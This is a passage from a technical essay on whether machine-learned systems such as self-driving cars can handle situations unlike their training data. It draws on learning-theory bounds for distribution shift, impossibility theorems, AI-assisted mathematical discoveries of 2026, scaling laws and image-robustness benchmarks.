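Another definition counts a prediction as interpolation when the new case has many training examples close by. Mitra (2021), in *Fitting Elephants*, studies a method that predicts by averaging the nearest examples, giving the closest ones far more weight. Mitra shows that for a broad class of functions the method's error approaches the lowest achievable as the examples accumulate. In one illustration, the method learns the line $y = x$ from 50 noisy points between 0 and 1. Its predictions follow the line well between the points but stay flat beyond the last one, while the true line keeps rising.

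The number of examples this method needs grows roughly as

$$n \sim (1/\varepsilon)^{1 + d/(2\alpha)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable excess error, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ a measure of how smooth the function is. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ten dimensions require about a million examples, 20 require 100 billion, and 100 require $10^{51}$. Mitra suggests that deep networks may succeed in a similar way if natural images really vary in only about ten independent respects. Nobody has shown that they do, and a street may vary in more.

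According to the National Academies, safety depends on a closely related assumption, that the right response varies smoothly. Engineers must assume this because nobody can collect an example of every camera image combined with every laser scanner reading, so the training data never fully specify what a system should do. An input between two training examples should then get a response between theirs. The National Academies use "between" informally, and add that some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting even this requirement.

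The right response can change abruptly between similar situations. Suppose a car has learned to steer right around a bollard slightly to the left of its path, and left around one slightly to the right. Averaging these responses for a bollard dead ahead would send the car straight into it. To avoid this, the car needs to have learned more than an average, such as the rule that it must pass on one side or the other.

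Drone racing is a physical example of skill that depends on training in similar conditions. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train controllers that, according to the National Academies, beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily beat the controllers, even though the new track had no new kinds of object and the physics of flight was the same. But the pilots had more varied experience, and a controller that had practised on thousands of tracks might have kept its lead. The race is therefore good evidence that superhuman performance can be narrow, but weaker evidence that narrowness is unavoidable.

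### Recombining learned parts

A model might also handle a new case by combining parts or rules it has learned. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a large language model as a store of millions of small text-processing programs. To explain list sorting in the style of a pirate, the model retrieves what it has learned about sorting and then applies a pirate-style program. Chollet still calls this interpolation, because the model moves among things it has memorised. He contrasts it with landing a rocket on the moon, which people did within a few attempts by working out the physics, and says a network would have needed thousands or millions of trial launches.

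*Deep Learning with Python* then describes language models as "helpless" when faced with anything without a direct equivalent in their training data. That judgement is out of date, as the mathematics below shows. The definition is also weak because a model that only recombines may still handle cases far beyond its training data. Small sets of rules can generate enormous numbers of cases, as with the artificial grammars of the previous section, and every formal proof combines axioms and permitted steps that were available beforehand.

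### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns as many, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. The Jacobian conjecture, stated in general form in 1939, held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's language model Fable. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), writes it out in full. With the variables renamed, it sends $(x, y, z)$ to the three numbers

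$$\begin{aligned}
&(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\
&y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy),\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. The map therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in all higher ones.

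The counterexample takes minutes to check but was much harder to find. Tao counts 1,299 equations that must hold for the determinant of a map of this degree to be constant, whereas a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. The model also could not have copied it from a nearby example, since nobody knew of one. The literature instead contained many failed proofs of the conjecture, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* suggests that the model combined a learned intuition for where to look with extensive computation.

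The other famous result concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows no faster than $n^{1+o(1)}$, where the exponent approaches 1 as $n$ increases. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs, for a fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which $\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, which is enough because any fixed positive value refutes the conjecture.

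Their account traces the model's ideas to earlier work. Erdős's best construction was a square grid, which mathematicians can treat as the set of complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are whole numbers. Erdős kept this number system fixed and used more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and used a sequence of larger and larger number systems. Other mathematicians had already built such sequences and published a counting argument like the model's. The model was new in applying these tools to this problem and in letting the number systems grow without limit.

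The *Remarks*, by nine mathematicians, give differing views of how much originality this required. Arul Shankar sees "original ingenious ideas". Timothy Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed only a short list of hints to find the proof. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble them. Jacob Tsimerman warns against calling a finished proof obvious. He had briefly looked for a counterexample and considered number systems of increasing size, but found that approach intimidating.

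Two further results make luck or memory an unlikely explanation. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) ran another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the unit distance problem without internet access, and the model reached the same central approach after 15 rounds of exploration. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reports on First Proof, a project that gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. For seven of the problems, expert referees accepted a solution from at least one system.

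These discoveries make it hard to defend the second premise by saying that learned models only interpolate. If interpolation means staying close to known examples, the claim is false of these models, because the known work on both conjectures mostly pointed the wrong way. If it includes recombining known techniques, the claim may be true, but it no longer implies that a model will fail when it meets something new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes Peter Sarnak's proposed experiment to test for more than recombination. He would ask an AI system to decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a problem in number theory, from its elementary statement alone, without outside data or theory.

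### Proofs can be checked before anyone relies on them

Marcus (2026) called the unit distance result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, but objected in a post on X to assuming that success on easily verified mathematics carries over to everything else, particularly when nobody knows how many attempts failed. Tao also warns that developers announce successes but not failures, and Wood makes the same point about the unit distance result.

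Failures matter less in mathematics because a checker can discard them. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in 100, and its attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3 percent. The mathematician keeps the correct proof and loses little by discarding the other attempts. A car with the same success rate at an unfamiliar junction would fail 99 times in 100, and it can't undo the failures. Occasionally solving a hard problem shows what a model is capable of, but the second premise is about reliability, which is how consistently the model succeeds.

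Mathematical proofs can also be checked almost independently of the model that produced them. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used a proof-checking program to confirm Alpöge's map the day it was announced. *Beyond the Library* (2026) translated the unit distance disproof into 14,831 lines of code for another checker, Lean, and assumed only two earlier theorems without proof.

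Engineers can also check some physical actions in advance, for instance by simulating a planned path to see whether it leads to a collision. But the simulator has only the description of the street that the car's model supplies. If the model has labelled the electric unicycle as a pedestrian, the simulated rider moves at walking pace and the path looks clear. The checker in mathematics, by contrast, is given the complete problem.

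The second premise therefore holds only in a weaker form than Marcus's slogan suggests. A learned model can respond correctly in a situation quite unlike its training examples, and some now do so on problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. But when the examples fit several rules, as the even numbers did, the model's design and training determine which rule it follows, and a good score on familiar cases does not show whether that rule is the right one. Following the wrong rule is more dangerous in driving, where the first sign of the error may be a collision, than in mathematics, where the result is a discarded proof.

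## What learning theory guarantees when conditions change

Marcus's network failed on odd numbers because its training examples fitted more than one rule. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of drawing conclusions from samples, shows that this problem is general. The theory gives strong guarantees when new cases come from the training distribution. When they come from a different distribution, every guarantee depends on an assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones, and the training set alone cannot confirm that assumption.

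### The guarantee for unchanged conditions

Unlike the test photographs, the training photographs shape the model, so a low error on them could be luck. If engineers try enough candidate models, one of them may happen to fit. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a limit on how much luck can contribute. Suppose the engineers choose a model $f$ from a list of $M$ candidates that they fixed in advance. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model on the list satisfies

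$$R(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$\hat{R}(f)$ is the error rate on the $n$ training photographs, $R(f)$ is the expected error rate, as before, and $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a sample so misleading that the bound fails. With a million candidates, a million photographs and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is about 0.003, so a model that mislabels 2.0 percent of its training photographs should mislabel at most 2.3 percent of new ones. Raising the number of candidates to a trillion increases this margin only from 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, because the bound depends on the logarithm of $M$.

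The proof has two steps. For a single model chosen before anyone looks at the data, the training error is below the expected error by more than $t$ with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that this happens to at least one of the $M$ candidates is at most $M$ times that bound. Setting $Me^{-2nt^2}$ equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the formula.

The first step relies on the shared distribution. Princeton University's *ERM, Finite Classes and the Uniform Convergence Property* states Hoeffding's inequality for independent draws from one distribution. The inequality bounds how far their average is likely to be from that distribution's mean. If the car then drives somewhere else, the inequality still holds, but $R(f)$ remains the error rate on the original roads.

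Even without a shift, this version of the bound is useless for a large network. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so with a million photographs the allowance is about 3.3, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a version that replaces $1/M$ with a weight $P(f)$, which the engineers assign to each candidate before seeing the data. If they give simpler networks more weight and training finds one with a weight of $2^{-20{,}000}$, the allowance is about 8 percentage points, however many other candidates there are. Theorists have therefore got better at explaining why large networks do well on familiar kinds of data, but their explanations still assume that the training data and the new data come from the same distribution.

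### A bound that allows for change

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on mail from its existing users and installs it for a new one. This is the opening example of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They show that the filter's error on the new user's mail is at most the sum of three terms:

$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f) \le R_{\text{train}}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P_{\text{train}}, P_{\text{deploy}}) + \lambda.$$

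The first term is the filter's error on the existing users' mail. The second measures how far the two kinds of mail differ. To compute it, take two filters from the class under consideration and count how often they disagree, first on the old mail and then on the new. Half of $d$ is the largest gap between these two rates that any pair of filters produces. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing which filter is right, so the company can estimate this term from unlabelled messages. (The full theorem adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

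The last term is the combined error of the best single filter for both groups:

$$\lambda = \min_{g}\,\big[R_{\text{train}}(g) + R_{\text{deploy}}(g)\big].$$

If the trained filter misclassifies 2 percent of the old mail, disagreements rise by at most 5 percentage points, and the best joint filter misclassifies 1 percent of the old mail and 2 percent of the new, the trained filter should misclassify at most 10 percent of the new user's mail.

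The proof compares the trained filter $f$ with the best joint filter $g$. Whenever $f$ is wrong about one of the new user's messages, either $g$ is wrong too or the two disagree. They disagree on the new mail at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often than on the old, and whenever they disagree on the old mail, one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and the $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ gives the three terms.

The company cannot estimate $\lambda$ from unlabelled mail. Suppose newsletters make up a fifth of everybody's mail, and the existing users want them but the new user considers them spam. The messages look the same for both, so $d$ is zero. But any single filter will misclassify each newsletter for one side or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 20 percent. A filter with no errors on the old mail gets a fifth of the new user's mail wrong. The company cannot detect these errors until the new user starts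 marking messages. Ben-David and colleagues devote the second half of their analysis to combining a few such labels with the many old ones.

Sixteen years later, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proves a sharper bound that still depends on $\lambda$ and a measure of how the inputs differ, but has no separate term for training error. Stavropoulos also warns about a common remedy, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. This reduces the visible difference between the two distributions but can increase $\lambda$ by any amount without the engineers seeing the increase.

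Another remedy is to train a network to represent both kinds of input so that they look alike. In *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed by counterexample that such a representation and a low training error do not guarantee success. Suppose, for example, that two cities each have as many cyclists as pedestrians. A network could match the first city's cyclists with the second city's pedestrians, and the first city's pedestrians with the second city's cyclists. The two sets of images would then look statistically identical in the network's representation, but a classifier that was perfect in the first city would always be wrong in the second.

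### Two worlds with the same data

The impossibility results in this field rest on the same simple argument. It involves two hypothetical worlds whose traffic would be identical in every situation the training set covers. In both, a share $p$ of the encounters after deployment involves new kinds of vehicle, such as the electric unicycle. These vehicles always give way to cars in world A and never do in world B. The car has to predict whether they will give way.

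The training data are the same in both worlds, so any learning method produces the same model in both. Each prediction about a new vehicle is right in one world and wrong in the other. The error rates that these encounters cause therefore satisfy

$$e_A + e_B = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \max(e_A, e_B) \ge \frac{p}{2}.$$

If a tenth of encounters are of new kinds, the model is wrong in at least 5 percent of all encounters in one of the two worlds. A larger training set doesn't help, because the two worlds are identical in everything it could contain. Unlabelled pictures of the new vehicles don't help either, because the worlds contain the same pictures and differ only in what the riders do next.

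Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove results of this kind for every method that lacks labelled examples from the new conditions. They consider three assumptions that might make learning possible:

- The inputs in training and in use are similar.
- Some model in the class has a low error in both.
- Each input has the same right answer in use as in training, so that the change is a pure covariate shift.

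If either of the first two assumptions is missing, the others together are not enough. The two worlds of traffic show this for the first assumption. In each, a perfect model exists and the right answers never change, but the new vehicles do not resemble anything in the training set.

The second assumption can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose a model learns from the odd-numbered houses on a long street, then has to classify the even-numbered ones, and can only divide the street at a single point. A single dividing point can barely distinguish the two sets of houses, because both are spread evenly along the street. But every even-numbered house could have the opposite answer from its neighbours across the road. Then no dividing point would work well for both sides, and the model couldn't detect this from the odd-numbered houses alone.

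The same theorems cover reweighting training examples to resemble the new inputs. For some pairs of tasks with exactly the same training inputs, reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

*Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to safety. It considers systems such as power grids, for which engineers have records of past conditions and the grid's responses. The engineers know the conditions for the coming season but not the responses, and they want to know whether the grid will exceed its limits in more than a tolerated share $\alpha$ of cases. If more than $\alpha$ of the new conditions fall outside the records, there is always a safe system and an unsafe one that fit the records equally well. The proof makes a safe system unsafe by adding a force that acts only under conditions missing from the records. An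 alarm that wrongly goes off for the safe system 10 percent of the time will then detect the unsafe one at most 10 percent of the time, which is no better than an alarm that sounds at random.

Some engineers let a model keep adjusting itself to unlabelled data after deployment. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, show that the choice between adjusting and leaving the model alone faces the same obstacle. In their numerical example, the unlabelled inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, but the error rates are reversed:

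| | Leave the model alone | Adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 56.25% | 25.00% |
| World B | 21.00% | 52.75% |

If both worlds are equally likely, any rule for choosing picks the worse option at least half the time. Its average error is therefore at least 15.6 percentage points higher than if it always chose correctly, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

Suppose, for example, that a medical scanner's readings average higher at a new hospital than they did in training. The threshold for diagnosing disease should go up if the new machine reads too high, but down if more of the patients are ill. The average is the same in either case, so an engineer who looks only at the average cannot know which correction to make. The full spread of the readings might settle the question here, and Jhawar and Wang stress that richer evidence sometimes does. In their experiments with images, changing only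 the order in which the same pictures arrived could change which method worked best, and a summary that ignored the order could not show this.

### Assumptions that make extrapolation possible

The most direct way out is to assume that the training set covers everything, if unevenly. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, expresses this with a ratio $C$. If every situation is at least $C$ times as common in training as it is in use, then

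$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f) \le \frac{1}{C}\,R_{\text{train}}(f).$$

With $C = 0.1$, a model that errs on 0.1 percent of training cases errs on at most 1 percent in use. This covers a situation that has become ten times more common. For the electric unicycle, $C$ is zero, so the bound doesn't limit the error. The bound is also weak when the training error cannot get close to zero. With $C = 0.1$, a training error of 3 percent guarantees only that the error in use is at most 30 percent.

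Even when the training data cover the conditions of use, learning can require an impractical number of examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner consider engineers who know that some model in a small class is perfect for the conditions of use, but have no such guarantee for the training distribution. Even if every situation is at least half as common in training as in use, some classes of models require a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. For images of only 100 black or white pixels, the engineers would need about $10^{15}$ examples to get an error below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The theorem concerns the hardest such classes, and an assumption about smoothness can reduce the number of examples needed. Ben-David describes a guarantee for copying the answer of the nearest training example, which holds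 when the boundaries between categories run through regions with few examples.

*Extreme values.* Statisticians have a well-developed method for predicting beyond the largest value on record. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review its use in machine learning. The method rests on a theorem that, for most well-known distributions, values above a high threshold $u$ follow nearly the same family of curves:

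$$\mathbb{P}(X > x \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\gamma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ the heaviness of the tail. Suppose a weather station has recorded rainfall for 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and 100 of those days exceeded 50 millimetres. From these 100 days a statistician estimates $\sigma = 10$ millimetres and $\gamma = 0.2$. The formula then predicts more than 199 millimetres on about one day in 100,000, a period ten times as long as the record. If $\gamma$ is really 0.1, the figure drops to about 150 millimetres, so the prediction is sensitive to $\gamma$, which the statistician estimated from only 100 observations.

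Similar results exist for classification. Under an assumption about how the inputs jointly behave in their tails, the best classifier for very large inputs depends only on their proportions, not their size, so engineers can train it on the most extreme examples they have and apply it further out. The guarantee depends on the number of extreme examples rather than the size of the whole training set.

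Extreme value theory extrapolates to larger values of a quantity that is already measured. It assumes that training and use share one distribution and that the distribution's tail continues in a regular way. It could help predict a gust stronger than any on record, but it provides no scale for treating a new kind of vehicle as an extreme version of an old one. Engelke and colleagues state the general limit that regions without data provide no information, so any statistical guarantee there requires additional assumptions.

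*An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) defines interpolation and extrapolation for whole environments instead of single inputs. If a system has data from two cities, an interpolation is any mixture of them, such as 70 percent of the first and 30 percent of the second. An extrapolation goes slightly beyond this range, for example 120 percent of the first city minus 20 percent of the second, which exaggerates how the first differs from the second.

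They then analyse a game of $T$ rounds. In each round the learner chooses a model, an adversary chooses a mixture, and the learner incurs the resulting loss and may update the model. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. For interpolation, the lowest regret that a learner can guarantee grows as $\log T$. For extrapolation, no method can guarantee that the average regret becomes low if the adversary reacts to each move. If the adversary must fix the whole sequence in advance, the learner can hold its regret to about $\sqrt{T}$. Ignoring constants, after 10,000 rounds the average regret per round is about 0.001 for interpolation and 0.01 for extrapolation with a fixed sequence, and both keep falling.

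So extrapolation does not require vastly more data, but it is much harder computationally. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that making the average regret fall at all is NP-hard for extrapolation, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. They call the computational gap between interpolation and extrapolation exponential. They also show that ordinary training on everything seen so far is optimal for interpolation, and that a version with added random noise is optimal for extrapolation. Other training methods can therefore do better only by using further assumptions.

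This result is more hopeful than the two-world argument, but it assumes an easier problem. New environments must be recombinations of known ones. The learner finds out its loss after every round, and early mistakes count only towards an average, whereas a car's first mistake might kill someone. The proofs also assume a bowl-shaped loss function with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have.

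*Stable causes.* Suppose a model predicts how far a car will travel before it stops. In the training data, long stopping distances go together with wet roads, and wet roads with moving windscreen wipers, so the model could rely on the wipers. That shortcut fails on a clear, icy morning. The physical relation holds on ice as well as on asphalt:

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction between tyre and road, and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 kilometres an hour the car needs about 14 metres to stop when $\mu$ is 0.7 and about 98 metres when it is 0.1, and the formula gives the second figure even if nobody has ever recorded a stop on ice.

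Several theorems show that a model using only the causes of an outcome will continue to work if those causes keep the same relation to the outcome while everything else changes. Finding those causes is difficult. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if a shortcut works equally well in all the training environments, the data do not show that it is unstable, so the environments have to differ in ways that change how well it works. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that most of these guarantees require the relevant variables to be recorded. A camera, for example, records pixels but not friction.

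Finally, Zheng and colleagues show that an added assumption can avoid their own impossibility result. They assume that, in a network's learned representation, safe cases continue to look like earlier safe cases and unsafe cases like earlier unsafe ones, so that only the proportions change. On simulated faults in a power grid, their test raised false alarms 10 percent of the time, as intended, and missed a dangerous change only 1 percent of the time. They changed only the proportions in that experiment, so the assumption held by design. When they violated it in a simpler simulation, the test still decided correctly as long as the violation was smaller than the system's margin of safety.

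### From "no guarantee" to "unsafe"

Some critics treat the lack of a guarantee as nearly decisive. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, meaning that data collected at one time do not represent what comes later. If so, the data a system receives in use always follow a different distribution from its training data, and even an excellent test score guarantees nothing about future performance.

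That conclusion is too strong, because the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the shift. If one encounter in 10,000 is of a new kind and the rest are unchanged, the error rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points. Those encounters might include most of the fatal ones, but a regulator who knew this limit could weigh that risk, which would be impossible knowing only that the distributions differ.

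The impossibility theorems also concern worst cases. They prove that the model fails in some possible world, but not that we are likely to live in it. The unsafe grid in the proof by Zheng and colleagues has a hidden force that acts only outside the engineers' records, and few engineers would expect to find one. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider worst-case analysis appropriate when even a tiny mistake is fatal, but far too conservative elsewhere, because conditions rarely change in the way that would cause the greatest possible loss. This reasoning doesn't apply to attackers, since a person who puts stickers on stop signs is looking for the kind of failure that the theorems prove is possible.

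Safety does not always require a correct prediction, either. Jhawar and Wang prove that evidence is sufficient for choosing an action if one action is best in every world compatible with that evidence. A car that cannot predict whether the unicycle will give way may still be able to determine that slowing down is best either way. To do so, it would have to detect that it is in such a situation, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

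The most serious objection to using these theorems against machine learning is that they apply to every learner. The two-world proof covers any procedure that turns past experience into present answers, including a human driver. Someone who learned to drive where flashing headlights mean "after you" will misread them in a country where they mean "I'm not stopping", and software with the first country's custom written in as a rule would make the same mistake. If the theorems showed that learned systems are unsafe, they would show the same of people and conventional software, and would give no reason to prefer either to learned systems.

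People have information that a camera model lacks, for example that the unicycle's rider wants to avoid being hit. This knowledge comes from outside the training set of street photographs, and the theorems don't rule out a machine having it too.

### The case for explicit assumptions

Since every learner needs assumptions, critics of machine learning reasonably prefer systems whose assumptions engineers can read. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the explicit equations of traditional control engineering with neural networks, which represent a system only implicitly, through data. The stopping formula assumes constant friction and a level road. An engineer can see this, test whether it is true of a particular hill, and correct the formula if it isn't. A network trained on stopping distances also makes assumptions,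 but they are spread over all its parameters. According to Engelke and colleagues, the flexibility that makes neural networks good at interpolation also makes their behaviour arbitrary where information is missing. They report that weather models learned from data have generalised less well than physical models to record-breaking events, as the critics would expect.

The reply works best where scientists already know the relevant laws. Nobody has written equations for recognizing a pedestrian in a pattern of pixels, and engineers turned to learning because earlier attempts with hand-written rules fell short. An explicit assumption can also be false, as with the rule about flashing headlights. Ullrich and colleagues themselves note that causal methods run into hidden variables in practice, and they want to use control theory to analyze learned systems, not replace them. A car usually combines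 the two approaches. The stopping formula is explicit, but the car must estimate the friction, and if it uses a learned model of how ice looks, it can be wrong about a kind of ice that is missing from the training set.

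## The case that more data and larger models close the gap

When a car encounters a kind of ice that its training set lacks, its makers can photograph that ice and retrain the model. The third premise is that such additions do not reduce failures enough, even with larger models. Opponents of the premise, often called scalers, expect a large model with very broad training data to cope with most situations missing from that data.

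The electric unicycle illustrates their reasons. It is missing from one fleet's million street photographs, but people have posted pictures of it on the web for years, so a model trained on billions of web images has probably seen some. Even if it hasn't, a large model will have learned about wheels, riders and how a balancing body leans, and it can apply that knowledge to a vehicle it has never seen. A model that can reason in words might also work out that a person gliding upright at forty kilometres an hour must be standing on something with a motor and will need some distance to stop.

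### The arithmetic of scaling laws

The scalers' confidence rests on scaling laws, which engineers have measured many times. In the usual form, a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data $D$:

$$\text{error} \approx a\,D^{-b}.$$

Engineers fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to a series of training runs. To cut the error tenfold, they need $k$ times as much data, where $k^b = 10$, so $k = 10^{1/b}$. The cost of an improvement therefore depends very strongly on $b$:

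| $b$ | Error removed by doubling the data | Data for a tenfold cut | Data for a thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 0.3 | 19% | about 2,150 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.1 | 7% | 10 billion times | $10^{30}$ times |

Text is towards the expensive end. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported an exponent of about 0.095 for data in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Two years later, a DeepMind team fitted a formula with a separate term for the number of parameters $N$ in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

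$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

$L$ is the loss in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text is, which training can't change. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16. Ten times as much text would reduce the last term to 0.09, which would lower the total loss by only 4 percent.

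A small drop in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. If a task has 100 steps and a single error ruins it, a model that errs on 3 percent of steps finishes the task about 5 percent of the time. At a 1 percent error rate it succeeds about 37 percent of the time, and at 0.1 percent, about 90 percent. A slow decline in error can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at base difficulty.

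The supply of data is a more serious obstacle. *Not Every AI Problem is a Data Problem* (Rodchenko, Noy and Scherrer, 2025) points out that most scaling laws assume an endless supply of good data, while good human writing is finite. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, about 20 times what Meta used to train its Llama 3 models that year. With a scaling exponent of 0.28, training on 20 times as much text cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by a little more than half. Models can generate more examples, but Rodchenko and colleagues think this works mainly where a program can check the results, as in mathematics and coding.

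Engineers can also improve on the exponent, because it partly reflects how they choose their examples. Most of the next million street photographs will show things the model already handles. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) showed in theory and in image experiments that error can fall faster than a power law if engineers keep only the most informative examples. A company that searches its recordings for rare cases can likewise reduce the number its model mishandles faster than one that samples them at their natural frequency.

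Engineers usually fit scaling laws to the error on held-out examples from the training distribution, so they need other experiments to find out how models perform in situations unlike those in the training data.

### Image classifiers on new photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, even though the categories were the same and the photographs looked much like the old ones. But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and each gain on the old test came with a slightly larger gain on the new one.

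Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, extended the comparison to 204 models and 213 test conditions. A better model usually does better on any test, so they asked whether a model exceeded what its ordinary accuracy predicted. If $\beta$ is the curve that relates old accuracy to new accuracy for standard models, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

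$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big).$$

If standard models that score 76 percent on the old test score 64 percent on the new one, a model that scores 76 and 70 percent has an effective robustness of 6 points, the amount by which it beats them on the new test. Most techniques designed to make models robust achieved almost no effective robustness on naturally occurring shifts. Larger and more varied training sets helped in several cases but left most of the gap.

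*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) found the same close relation between accuracy on old and new data in satellite images and in wildlife photographs from cameras at new sites. The relation was much weaker in some other cases, such as tissue slides from a different hospital. Where it holds, it contradicts a crude version of the second premise, since progress on familiar images carries over to unfamiliar ones. It also means that a standard model improves on both tests, but its accuracy on the harder one does not catch up.

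CLIP, a model from OpenAI, departed from that pattern. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues trained it to match 400 million web images with their captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short description of each category, so it needs no labelled ImageNet examples. They compared CLIP with ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet that has the same accuracy on the original test.

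| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet test | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Newly collected photographs | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions and settings | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Photographs selected for being hard | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row overstates CLIP's advantage, because that test uses photographs chosen because a close relative of ResNet-101 got them wrong. The other rows are still strong evidence that a model's score on familiar images need not limit its performance on unfamiliar ones. When Radford and colleagues then fitted a classifier to ImageNet on top of CLIP's features, the classifier learned more about patterns specific to ImageNet than about the objects in its images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the shifted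 tests fell slightly.

CLIP may owe its success to general features, or to the many sketches and cartoons among the 400 million web images it was trained on. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested these explanations by training CLIP models on a web collection filtered to leave only natural photographs. The study concluded that a significant part of CLIP's performance on drawings comes from drawings in its training set. Which explanation is right doesn't matter to a passenger if the car recognises the unicycle, but it does matter for a vehicle that somebody invents next year. Today's web images cannot include that vehicle, so the car would need general features to recognise it.

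### Cars, and robots in unfamiliar homes

Driving shows similar regularities. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh and colleagues (2025) at Waymo trained a family of models on about 500,000 hours of driving to predict the motion of the car and surrounding road users. Prediction error fell as a power law in training compute. Performance also improved in closed-loop simulation, where the car acts on its own predictions. This is a harder test than predicting recorded traffic, because small mistakes can bring the car into positions that no human driver in the data reached.

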